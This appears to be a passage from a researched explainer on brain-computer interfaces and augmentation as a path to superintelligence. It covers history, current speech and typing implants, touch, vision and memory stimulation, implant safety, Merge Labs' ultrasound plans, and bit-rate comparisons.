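# Brain-computer interfaces, shared knowledge stores and human augmentation as a path to superintelligence

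## What would it mean to reach superintelligence by joining brains to machines?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both. Engineers build BCIs mostly for people who have lost an ability. Someone with paralysis, for example, can steer a cursor or a robotic arm by trying to move. By October 2026, only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted BCI in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026), and at least 21 of them had a device from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company.

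Some technologists expect this line of work to one day let healthy people connect their brains to computers, shared stores of knowledge or one another, and they think the connection will make those people more intelligent than any human who has ever lived. Raising a healthy person's abilities above their normal level is called augmentation, to distinguish it from restoring a lost function.

### Superintelligence and the routes to it

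In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. It would have to be much better than people at science, strategy, persuasion and nearly everything else that takes thinking. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Nor does a person who can type by thought or who never forgets a name.

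Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence, summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, so the outside world would seem slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is strongest on tasks that can be split into parts, and it improves when more members join or the members organize better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however many of them try. Companies and scientific communities are already collective intellects of a sort, so the collective form needs a high threshold. In *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leo and Pablo require performance that vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

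A brain-machine connection would suit some of these forms better than others. Neurons would still run at their biological pace, so any large gain in speed would have to come from the machine's share of the work. The goal of linking many brains together is the collective form. Some people hope to reach the quality form through an external cortex (or exocortex), a hypothetical computer system that would work as an added part of the brain.

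The book also lists five possible routes to superintelligence. The first is artificial intelligence. The second is whole brain emulation, in which technicians would preserve a brain, slice it thinly, image the slices, reconstruct the map of its connections and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. The third is improving biological cognition, for instance through genetics. The fourth is brain-computer interfaces. The fifth is better networks and organizations, meaning better ways for people and their machines to pool what they know. Joining minds to shared knowledge stores falls under both of the last two.

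According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought biological enhancement might produce a weak form of superintelligence by itself, but brain-computer interfaces probably would not produce superintelligence at all. Enhancement and better organizations could also speed up work on AI and emulation. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom argued that smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science, and so would bring forward the day when machines overtake them. He still favored enhancing people before then, because more competent people would manage the transition better.

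### How a device reads from a brain and writes to it

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that specialize in signaling. A neuron receives signals from others at synapses, the junctions where one cell releases chemicals that act on the next. These signals raise or lower the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along the cell's output fiber to synapses on other neurons. Spikes from a given neuron look much alike, so the information lies mainly in which neurons fire and when.

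Learning works largely by strengthening some synapses and weakening others. A device that records spikes picks up what the brain is doing at the moment, but most of what a person knows is stored in these synapses, which the recording does not capture directly.

An electrode can pick up a spike because a spike is a movement of electric charge. When a neuron fires, charged sodium atoms rush into the cell and leave the fluid just outside it slightly more negative for about a millisecond. A fine metal contact in that fluid registers the dip as a change of perhaps a ten-thousandth of a volt relative to a second contact farther away. Electronics amplify the signal, and software marks each time it crosses a set level. If several neurons lie near the same contact, the software can often tell them apart by the shape of their pulses. The dip fades quickly with distance, and beyond roughly a tenth of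 a millimeter a single neuron's spikes disappear into the background noise.

Each such contact is one channel of the interface. A program called a decoder turns the activity on all the channels into an output such as a cursor movement. To build a decoder, researchers typically ask the person to attempt or imagine known movements, record the neural activity during each one, and fit a statistical model that predicts the movement from the activity. This whole process is reading, which consists of recording neural activity and interpreting it.

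Writing to the brain means stimulating neurons to produce a perception, a movement or a memory. An electrode can do this by passing a small pulse of current, which shifts the voltage of the cells around it and pushes some of them over their firing threshold. But the current spreads and fires whichever neurons are close by. A memory of a face probably depends on a particular pattern among many scattered cells, so writing one would require knowing which cells to fire and in what order, and then making the change last. An interface that only reads can send a person's intentions to a computer faster, but the person still has to take in the computer's answer through their eyes or ears.

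How well a device can do either depends heavily on where it sits. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains that electrodes give the clearest signals when they rest right against the neurons. But pushing them deeper raises the risk of damage, and scar tissue can dull the signal over time. Surgeons also tend to implant a device in only one region, such as the area that controls movement, while memory and reasoning draw on regions all over the brain.

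Devices outside the skull avoid surgery but record brain activity in less detail. Bone and skin weaken the brain's electrical signals before they reach a sensor, so electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, records the blurred sum of very large numbers of neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's faint magnetic fields, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen with a room-sized scanner. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) lists resolution, portability and real-time use as weaknesses of these methods.

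Ultrasound is the newest attempt to get around this trade-off. Active neurons draw more blood, and ultrasound can measure changes in blood volume in patches of about a tenth of a millimeter. The systems that Zhang reviewed produce an image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but the blood takes one to two seconds to respond, which is at least a thousand times the length of a spike. Ultrasound can therefore show where the brain is active over a wide area, but it misses the timing of individual spikes.

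The risks of brain surgery are harder to justify for augmentation than for medicine. Will Biederman, who designed a chip that Neuralink licensed and now runs a company developing a wearable ultrasound interface, told Infobae that because of those risks, an implant must offer a very high level of safety and benefit. An early, imperfect device may offer enough benefit to a person who cannot move or speak. A healthy person already has hands and a phone, so an implant would have to work better than those by enough to justify an operation.

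### A tool, a connection, or a part of the mind

Talk of "merging" with machines tends to run three different ideas together.

The most familiar way to join a brain to a machine is to use a computer as a tool. The person types a question, the machine displays an answer, and the person reads it, so everything passes through the senses and muscles. Engelbart (1962) noted in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that a person affects the world only through limited motor channels, acting on information received through limited sensory channels.

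A BCI connects the brain to a computer without going through the body's nerves and muscles, but it doesn't necessarily change anything else. A man who moves a cursor with an implant is still using his laptop as a tool, much as he would with a mouse.

To become a working part of the mind, a computer would have to do some of a person's remembering, recognizing or reasoning, and the person would have to draw on the results as directly as on their own memories, without composing a query and reading a reply. This may not require an implant. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that a notebook could count as part of a forgetful man's memory if he always carried it, consulted it without effort and trusted what he found in it. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but the argument at least shows that how a computer connects to the brain is a separate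 question from what it does in the mind. A record speed for typing by thought is evidence about the connection, not about whether the computer has become part of the mind.

It can also be unclear whose intelligence has grown. Engelbart attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system of a trained human with language, methods and equipment. This is a sensible way to study an architect at a workstation, but it can mislead when applied to a person with a very capable AI, because the pair could perform superhumanly while the person contributed almost nothing. A fairer test of augmentation would be to remove the person and see how much worse the system performs.

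### From Ashby to Merge Labs

The idea began with amplifying intelligence, and for decades it had little to do with implants. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956), a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), started from the limits of human intelligence and an analogy with mechanical power. Humanity became physically powerful when James Watt's steam engine let a small effort at the controls direct a much larger flow of energy from fuel, not by breeding stronger laborers. Ashby thought that intelligence was basically a matter of selecting good options out of many, and that a machine could amplify this too.

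Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* illustrates the point with chess. If a programmer writes down every good move in advance, the computer can be no better than the programmer. But a machine that examines more alternatives, records its successes and failures, and decides faster than the programmer can end up choosing better moves. The example only partly supports the case for augmenting humans, because the computer becomes the better player.

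The word "cyborg" came from space medicine. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) proposed adapting astronauts' bodies to space instead of carrying an earthly environment with them. One of their devices was a capsule under the skin that released a drug slowly, and they had a photograph of a 220-gram rat with one in place. A system combining such a pump with a sensor could regulate blood pressure by comparing the measured pressure with a reference value and adjusting the dose. The cyborg's machinery was meant to handle the work of regulating the body without the astronaut's attention, leaving the astronaut free to explore and think, but nothing in the proposal would have improved the thinking itself.

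*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), published the same year, did aim at thinking. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing, hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and that the partnership would think as no human brain had done. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider based this case partly on a small experiment from 1957, in which he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For instance, he spent hours on calculations to put six sets of measurements in the same form, and then needed only a few seconds to compare them. He acknowledged that this was a sample of one, but it pointed to clerical work as the bottleneck, and a computer could take over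 that work without a brain implant.

Although Licklider wrote of coupling brains to computers, the equipment he described in the paper consisted of shared writing surfaces, wall displays and speech recognition. He also sketched a "thinking center" that would combine the functions of a library with computing, and a network of such centers connected to individual users. This was an early description of an external knowledge store, meaning knowledge kept outside any one brain and open to many users.

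Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and claimed only that a fairly long interim would come first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," Licklider added. Anyone who proposes augmentation today also needs such an interim, and has to say how long it will last.

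Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, described in more detail how people could be tightly coupled to computers without surgery. In the 1962 report, an architect designs a building on a computer-driven screen while a computerized "clerk" redraws the hillside as he excavates it and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road on midsummer mornings. Engelbart thought that people's effectiveness was unlikely to be "intelligence limited" and that better tools and methods could raise it enormously. To show how much tools matter, his team tied a pencil to a brick, found that writing became slower, clumsier and more tiring, and asked what sort of civilization would have developed with nothing better to write with. The demonstration proves little about thought itself, and Engelbart claimed only a little intuitive support from it. Still, his research program helped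 produce the mouse and the modern screen-based computer, and augmentation through such external tools has been by far the most successful kind to date.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later made the link with superintelligence explicit. In the 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity," he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. One possible route he listed was interfaces so intimate that their users could reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent, and he urged researchers to take this path as seriously as AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of a merger in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and later predicted that people would connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud.

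Musk and a group of scientists and engineers founded Neuralink in 2016. They planned to treat patients first and hoped eventually to join humans more closely with AI. The company has accepted the need for surgery to get a better signal, and it uses a robot to insert fine electrodes into the brain.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs*, published on January 15, 2026, describes Merge Labs as a research lab whose long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. It announced that OpenAI was joining the lab's first funding round but gave no dollar amount. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a co-founder of Merge Labs in a personal capacity. The round raised $252 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*, which cites Bloomberg. An unnamed source told TechCrunch that OpenAI was the largest investor, according to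 AiNews' *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs to advance brain computer interfaces*.

The founders told Core Memory that they would start with ultrasound, using proteins that attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect. The first device might sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might be fully external. Most of this technology does not yet exist in usable form. Gene therapy would presumably deliver the proteins, for example, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, a co-founder, said the work would probably take many years.

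Another co-founder, Sumner Norman, argued that restoration and augmentation lie on a continuum, because the technologies that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones. This is plausible for the hardware, but the decoding problem looks different. A paralyzed person's brain still produces commands to move the arm, so a decoder has a signal to find. Nobody knows what activity a decoder should look for, or what a device should write into the brain, to give a person an ability that no human brain has had.

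The proposal, from Ashby's amplifier to Merge Labs, depends on three questions. Can engineers connect brains to machines at a far larger scale and in far more detail than controlling a cursor requires? Would that connection make people superhumanly intelligent, or only give them quicker access to machines that do the thinking? And would it come before AI reaches superintelligence without being connected to brains?

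## What can brain implants read and write today?

Today's implants read from the brain much better than they write to it. The fastest turn attempted speech into text at nearly half the pace of normal conversation. Devices that write can make a person feel a touch on a finger or see a few spots of light. One experimental system has helped people remember pictures they had just looked at, but no device has put a fact or a skill into anyone's brain.

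### From spikes to sentences

Casey Harrell has one of the best-documented speech implants. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. His speech became very hard to understand, but his thinking stayed clear, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of the system he now uses to speak.

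In 2023, surgeons placed four electrode arrays in the strip of a man's cortex that controls the muscles of speech. Each array has 64 electrodes, each 1.5 millimeters long. Wires run under his scalp to connectors fixed to his skull, and every day his caregivers spend about 20 minutes connecting these to a cart of computers.

The electronics sample the voltage on each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. Software removes slow waves and the noise that neighboring electrodes share, then counts a spike whenever the voltage dips by more than 4.5 times that electrode's typical fluctuation. It also measures the total power in the frequency range where spikes occur, which captures some activity too faint to count as spikes. With two measurements per electrode, the decoder receives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

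The decoder is an artificial neural network. Every 80 milliseconds, it estimates how likely it is that Harrell is attempting each of the 39 phonemes (distinct speech sounds) of American English, or is silent. For training, the researchers know which sentence he was trying to say, and therefore which phonemes to expect and in what order, but not exactly when he attempted each one. So the training method adjusts the network to maximize the total probability of all the ways that sequence could line up with the recording. An extra "blank" output covers the moments when no new sound begins.

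The resulting stream of phonemes contains mistakes and has no reliable gaps between words, so a language model searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for sequences that fit both the sounds and ordinary English. If the decoder cannot distinguish "ship" from "chip," the rest of the sentence usually shows which is right. Words appear on the screen as he goes. When he finishes, a large language model rescores the best candidates, and a synthesizer can read the top-scoring one aloud in a voice based on recordings from before his illness. In the latest version, this final step takes a median of 1.8 seconds, but more than five seconds for sentences of 20 words or longer.

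A lot of the text version's accuracy comes from the language model's knowledge of English rather than from Harrell's neural signals. In 2025 the same group converted his neural activity directly into sound, without choosing words first. This gave him control over emphasis and melody in real time, but people who transcribed the result got a median of 44 percent of the words wrong, according to *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field. When they only had to pick the right sentence out of six, they succeeded 94 percent of the time. The language model would presumably help less with an idea that nobody had put into words before.

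For the implant to work, Harrell has to try to speak. At first he tried to speak aloud, and he later switched to mouthing words silently, which tired him less and raised his speed from about 30 words per minute to more than 50. The decoder picks up commands meant for the lips, tongue and larynx, which the brain sends at the very end of deciding what to say. Purely imagined speech produces a weaker signal in the same region. In 2025, Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded imagined sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary with at most 74 percent accuracy.

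### How the best readers compare

Over nearly two years, Harrell used his system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words with the system, at an average of 56 words per minute. With his earlier options, a head-controlled mouse and people trained to interpret his speech, he had communicated at between six and seven words per minute.

The system is less accurate in daily life than in tests, though. When Harrell repeated sentences from a screen, it got more than 99 percent of the words right if he tried to voice them and 96.5 percent if he mouthed them. Free conversation had no script to check against, so he rated each sentence himself. He marked 53 percent as exactly right, corrected another 13 percent, and called 26 percent "mostly correct." Card and colleagues add these together to report that 92 percent of sentences were at least mostly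 correct. But he called a sentence "mostly correct" if at least about two thirds of its words were right, and one sentence he rated that way was "very decision because you will see so many jokes." However, he often ran several sentences together, and then a single wrong word kept all of them from being rated exactly right.

Neuralink announced a faster result on October 28, 2026. One participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with a 125,000-word vocabulary and 5.8 percent of words wrong, according to *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The company did not say what task the participant was doing. If the participant was reading from a screen, Harrell's experience suggests that conversation will go less well. The trial plans to enroll about six people. Its main purpose is to record harm from the device or the surgery over 12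 months, and speech is a secondary measure.

Typing is the main alternative to decoding speech. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes an implant that decodes attempted finger movements. The participant looks at a picture of an ordinary keyboard on which each letter corresponds to one finger moving up, moving down or curling, which gives 30 possible movements for ten fingers. Two people tried it, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. Calibration took as few as 30 practice sentences. The man with the spinal cord injury reached 110 characters per minute, or about 22 words, with 1.6 percent of words wrong. The participant with ALS reached 47 characters per minute, according to Nature Asia.

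The faster typist had started at only 30 to 40 characters per minute. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy held steady, so most of the improvement probably came from his practicing a motor skill with fingers he could not move. This is encouraging for augmentation because it suggests that a person can get better at using an interface even when the interface itself improves little.

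The table compares these systems with two speech implants from 2023 and with healthy speakers. Figures for the 2023 implants come from two reviews, *Brain-to-Language Decoding* and *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the normal rate of conversation, and The Star's *Text-to-speech brain implant restores ALS patient's voice* (2024) gives the error rate for healthy people reading aloud.

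| System | People | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% | *Brain-to-Language Decoding* |
| Speech implant, Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% | *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* |
| Harrell, voicing prompts | 1 | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% | Card and colleagues |
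| Harrell, mouthing prompts | 1 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% | Card and colleagues |
| Finger typing, 2026 | 2 | spelled by letter | 22 and about 9 | 1.6% (faster typist) | Nature Asia |
| Neuralink speech, 2026 | 1 | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% | 凤凰网 |
| Healthy speakers | – | – | 160 | 1–2% reading aloud | *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*; The Star |

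Speeds have barely risen since 2023, but error rates have fallen sharply. Error rates also depend on vocabulary size, since a decoder with fewer words to choose from makes fewer mistakes. When researchers limited the 2023 implant with a 23.8 percent error rate to 50 words, its error rate dropped to 9.1 percent.

All of these results restore a lost function, and none of the speech systems comes close to a healthy speaker's pace. Typing and cursor control are nearer to normal. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company says that participants have typed at up to 40 words per minute by assigning letters to imagined fingers, and that one participant beat the average able-bodied mouse user on a cursor test in his first week. Forty words per minute would be slightly faster than the average for typing on a phone, which is about 36, but many people type twice as fast on a keyboard. El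 Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that Musk has promised output far beyond the fastest human speech or typing "in a few years." Neuralink's best speech result so far is half the speed of ordinary conversation.

### How many people have one

On November 25, 2026, Neuralink said it had worked with more than 30 participants, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The company had counted 12 in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. These numbers are far below the thousand that Musk predicted in July 2024 for 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

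The November announcement also said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a pivotal trial, a large late-stage study that a company uses to support its application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible, but the implant is still experimental. China has already approved an invasive BCI, one that requires surgery, for people with a form of partial paralysis, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

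### Writing touch and sight

The most successful device for writing to the nervous system is the cochlear implant, which more than a million people have received. About two dozen contacts in the inner ear stimulate the auditory nerve rather than the brain itself, and over weeks or months the brain learns to hear the crude pattern as speech. Getting useful hearing from so little input is a point in favor of augmentation, although the implant relies on a pathway that already exists to carry sound.

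Stimulating the brain directly works on the same principle. The somatosensory cortex contains a map of the body, so current at the spot for the index finger produces a sensation that seems to come from that finger. In 2016, Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh produced such sensations in a man whose hand was numb from a spinal cord injury, and he often described them as pressure. They later connected the electrodes to sensors in a robotic arm that he controlled with a second set of implants. With touch feedback on, the median time he needed to pick up and move objects fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. In 2025, Valle and colleagues stimulated several electrodes in patterns that made participants feel edges and movement across the skin. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) combined both aims in a person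 with complete tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs).

Vision is harder, because even a simple scene contains much more detail than a touch. A pulse of current in the visual cortex produces a phosphene, a small spot of light at a particular place in the visual field. In 2020, Beauchamp and colleagues stimulated several electrodes at once, treating each phosphene like a pixel on a screen, but people did not see the intended shape. They had more success stimulating the electrodes one after another, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm, and a blind participant could then recognize up to 86 simple shapes per minute. In 2021, Fernández and colleagues placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years. During the six months she had the implant, she could identify some letters and the edges of objects.

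Neuralink hopes to do better with Blindsight, which would send images from a camera to electrodes in the visual cortex. As of November 2026, the company had not implanted it in anyone and had published results only from monkeys, according to Clubic. Musk has said it will let even people born blind see. The experiments so far give little reason to expect this, since the woman in the 2021 study had been able to see for decades before she went blind, while the visual cortex of someone born blind has never received an image.

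### Strengthening a memory

Of current devices, the hippocampal memory prosthesis comes closest to writing knowledge into the brain. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of facts and events. Signals pass through it in stages, one of which runs from a region called CA3 to another called CA1.

In 2018, Hampson and colleagues worked with eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. Each patient saw a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. During the task, the researchers recorded spikes in two regions of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. They fitted a model that used the firing in CA3 to predict the CA1 firing that accompanied successful remembering. They then delivered the predicted pattern as pulses of current to the same CA1 sites while the patient was looking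 at a picture. Performance on the task improved by 37 percent. On a later test, which included pictures that patients had seen up to 75 minutes before, it improved by 35 percent.

These effects are large, but patients took in the content of each memory through their eyes, and the stimulation made the hippocampus more likely to keep it. It isn't certain that the pattern had to match the picture. Also in 2018, Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated a different area, at the side of the brain, whenever a program predicted from the patient's brain activity that a word was about to be forgotten. The pulses carried no information about the word, but 25 patients recalled about 15 percent more words.

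The Hampson group's successor study, by Roeder and colleagues in 2024, came closer to testing whether stimulation can carry content. The researchers used each patient's own recordings to work out a fixed stimulation pattern for each of several categories, such as animals or tools. They applied the pattern while the patient looked at a picture, and tested recognition later. In 14 patients, memory changed significantly in 22 percent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by only about two to one. Among patients who already had poor memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain, memory changed in 38 percent of combinations, with more than four improvements for each decline. A device that sometimes makes memory worse might still be worth having for a person with dementia, but a healthy person would have much less reason to accept it, and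 neither study shows that it could raise anyone's memory above a normal level.

Experiments in mice have gone further. In 2013, Ramirez and colleagues used genetic engineering to tag the neurons that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box. They then reactivated those neurons with light while shocking the mouse in a second box. Afterward, the mouse froze in fear in the first box, where it had never been shocked. The researchers had created a false association, but it relied on the mouse's own memory of the first box, and they could find the cells involved only because they had tagged them as the memory formed. This method would have no tagged cells to reactivate for a memory that the brain had never formed.

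### What electrodes do to the brain

Surgery to implant electrodes can cause bleeding or infection. The best long-term safety record comes from BrainGate, the research program whose trial Harrell joined. In 2023, Rubin and colleagues reported on 14 people who had lived with its implants for a combined 12,203 days. They counted 68 device-related problems, six of them serious. The most common was irritated skin around the connector, and there were no infections inside the skull, no deaths and no lasting disabilities caused by the implant. These results are reassuring, but a complication that affects one patient in 50 could easily not appear in a group of 14. Neuralink's implant is wireless and leaves no opening in the skin. The company says it has recorded no serious device-related harm.

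Implants can also fail without hurting anyone. Noland Arbaugh, who became Neuralink's first participant in January 2024, lost some of his cursor control within weeks because some of the flexible threads carrying the electrodes had slipped out of his brain. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 85 percent of the threads had stopped working. Engineers restored his control by changing the software that interprets the remaining signals. For later patients, Neuralink changed the surgery so that the brain moves less during the operation and the gap beneath the implant is smaller. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.

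Scar tissue is a slower threat. The brain reacts to an electrode as an injury, and support cells form a sheath around it that can push neurons away from the contact. Even so, more than 90 percent of the electrodes on each of Harrell's arrays still detected spikes after 19 months, and the pattern of activity across them stayed fairly similar. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes another person with ALS who used a simpler implant at home for about seven years.

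A more basic complaint is that electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Science Corporation, run by Neuralink's former president Max Hodak, has described the trade-off as destroying 10,000 cells to record from 1,000. The company considers this loss acceptable for a badly injured patient but a serious obstacle to scaling up.

A rough calculation suggests that the complaint is fair. Human cortex contains about 30,000 neurons per cubic millimeter, so an electrode 1.5 millimeters long has around 1,400 neurons within a tenth of a millimeter of its shaft, the zone where animal studies tend to find losses. If only a fifth of them die, the electrode kills 280 neurons, and it can typically distinguish signals from a handful at most. At that rate, Harrell's 256 electrodes would kill about 70,000 of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex, a loss he is unlikely to notice. A million such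 electrodes would kill 280 million, or nearly 2 percent of the cortex. Thinner threads with many contacts each, like Neuralink's, should kill fewer neurons for each one they record, but probably not few enough to eliminate the problem.

### Molecules and ultrasound in place of electrodes

Merge Labs wants to avoid this damage by using proteins and ultrasound instead of placing hardware in the brain tissue. Reading would require neurons to have a protein that changes how they reflect ultrasound when they fire. Writing would require a protein that makes them fire when ultrasound reaches them.

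Researchers have demonstrated parts of this separately. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder of Merge Labs and a professor at the California Institute of Technology, works with gas vesicles, hollow protein shells that some microbes use to float. They reflect ultrasound strongly, and Shapiro's laboratory has engineered versions whose echo changes in the presence of calcium, which enters a neuron when it fires. For writing, Duque and colleagues at the Salk Institute reported in 2022 that they gave neurons in mice an ultrasound-sensitive protein, then made the animals' limbs move with pulses of ultrasound.

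The demonstrations in larger brains used ultrasound to track blood flow, without special proteins. In 2023, Griggs, Norman, Shapiro and colleagues used this method in two monkeys to tell which of up to eight directions an animal was planning to move in. In 2024, Rabut and colleagues recorded a man's brain activity through a clear plastic window that replaced part of his skull, while he played a video game and a guitar. Both studies needed an opening in the bone because the skull weakens and distorts ultrasound. Blood flow also lags behind the activity of neurons.

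Even if the proteins work as hoped, the recordings will be less detailed than an electrode's. The finest detail in current ultrasound images of the brain is about a tenth of a millimeter across. A cube of cortex that size contains roughly 30 neurons, and their signals would blend together. But the device could cover far more of the brain than a few arrays in the motor cortex. It would also raise different safety questions, because there is no routine way to remove a gene from a person's neurons, whereas a surgeon can take out an electrode that causes trouble.

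## How much information can pass between a brain and a machine?

With today's best implants, a person can send a computer about ten bits per second, roughly as much as most people send with a mouse. In the other direction, a single eye sends the brain something like ten million bits per second, but people understand and remember only a tiny fraction of it. A faster connection would therefore help a healthy person only if the current one is slower than the brain.

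### What a bit measures

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Two bits settle a choice among four options, three bits a choice among eight, and a choice among N options takes log2(N) bits, so 20 yes-or-no questions can be enough to identify one thing out of a million. Bits measure how many alternatives a message rules out, not how important it is, so a "yes" carries one bit whether the question is trivial or serious.

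To measure cursor control, researchers typically show a grid of targets and highlight one at a time for the participant to select. They then calculate:

bit rate = log2(N − 1) × max(correct − incorrect, 0) / time

N is the number of targets, "correct" and "incorrect" are the numbers of right and wrong selections, and time is in seconds. The formula treats the grid as a keyboard in which one of the N keys has to be a delete key, so only N − 1 keys produce text. Each mistake cancels a correct selection, because a typist would have to press delete to undo it. The "max" keeps the score from falling below zero.

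Suppose a participant faces 64 targets and makes 42 correct selections and 2 incorrect ones in a minute. Each selection is worth log2(63), or 5.98 bits, and the participant gets credit for 40, the number correct minus the number incorrect. The bit rate is 5.98 × 40 / 60, or about 4.0 bits per second. A participant who was wrong half the time would score zero. BrainGate's *publications timeline* lists a measured result of 3.7 bits per second from February 2017.

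In October 2026, Neuralink reported that a participant known as P15 had reached 11.32 bits per second, up from the company's previous record of 10.39, according to CHIP.pl. On a grid of 900 squares, for example, P15's score would require about 69 correct selections per minute after subtracting mistakes. Neuralink is also working on a cursor that jumps straight to the target once the decoder has identified the intended one. This would save the time that a mouse-style cursor spends crossing the screen.

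Able-bodied people score 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), so P15 is slightly ahead. But scores from different tests are hard to compare. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which used a measure based on how difficult each target is to hit, mouse users scored only about 5 to 6 bits per second.

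### Putting speech on the same scale

The information in English text is harder to measure because its letters are not equally likely. After "th," for instance, an "e" is likely. Around 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text one letter at a time. They were right so often that each new letter gave them little information, and the usual estimate from this work is about one bit per character. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits.

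Neuralink's fastest speech result was 75 words per minute. At about six characters per word, counting the space, that is 450 characters per minute, or 7.5 per second. At one bit per character, the participant communicated at about 7.5 bits per second, or slightly less after accounting for errors. A language model helps a speech decoder so much because the neural signal then only has to supply the roughly one bit per character that the model can't predict.

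The measured bit rate can differ several-fold depending on the method. BrainGate lists its 2017 result as both 3.7 bits per second and 39 correct characters per minute, but by Shannon's estimate, 39 characters of English per minute is 0.65 bits per second. The higher number comes from a grid test, in which the next target is unpredictable. Similarly, Neuralink's cursor record is higher in bits per second than its speech result, but speech is still a much faster way to write text.

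The table puts some everyday activities on the same scale, assuming six characters per word and one bit per character. The average typing speed comes from a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, reported by Zimmer (2024). The speeds for fast typing, talking and reading come from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024).

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
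| Average typing | 51 | 5.1 |
| Casey Harrell's speech implant, daily use | 56 | 5.6 |
| Neuralink's speech implant | 75 | 7.5 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 12 |
| Talking at a comfortable pace | 160 | 16 |
| Reading | 280–450 | 28–45 |

Zheng and Meister calculate 10 bits per second for fast typing and 13 for talking, counting five characters per word. Other methods give higher numbers. One analysis of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second, but it left in much of the redundancy that Shannon's estimate removes. A transcript also leaves out tone and emphasis, which carry some information.

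### Why a sheep scored 200

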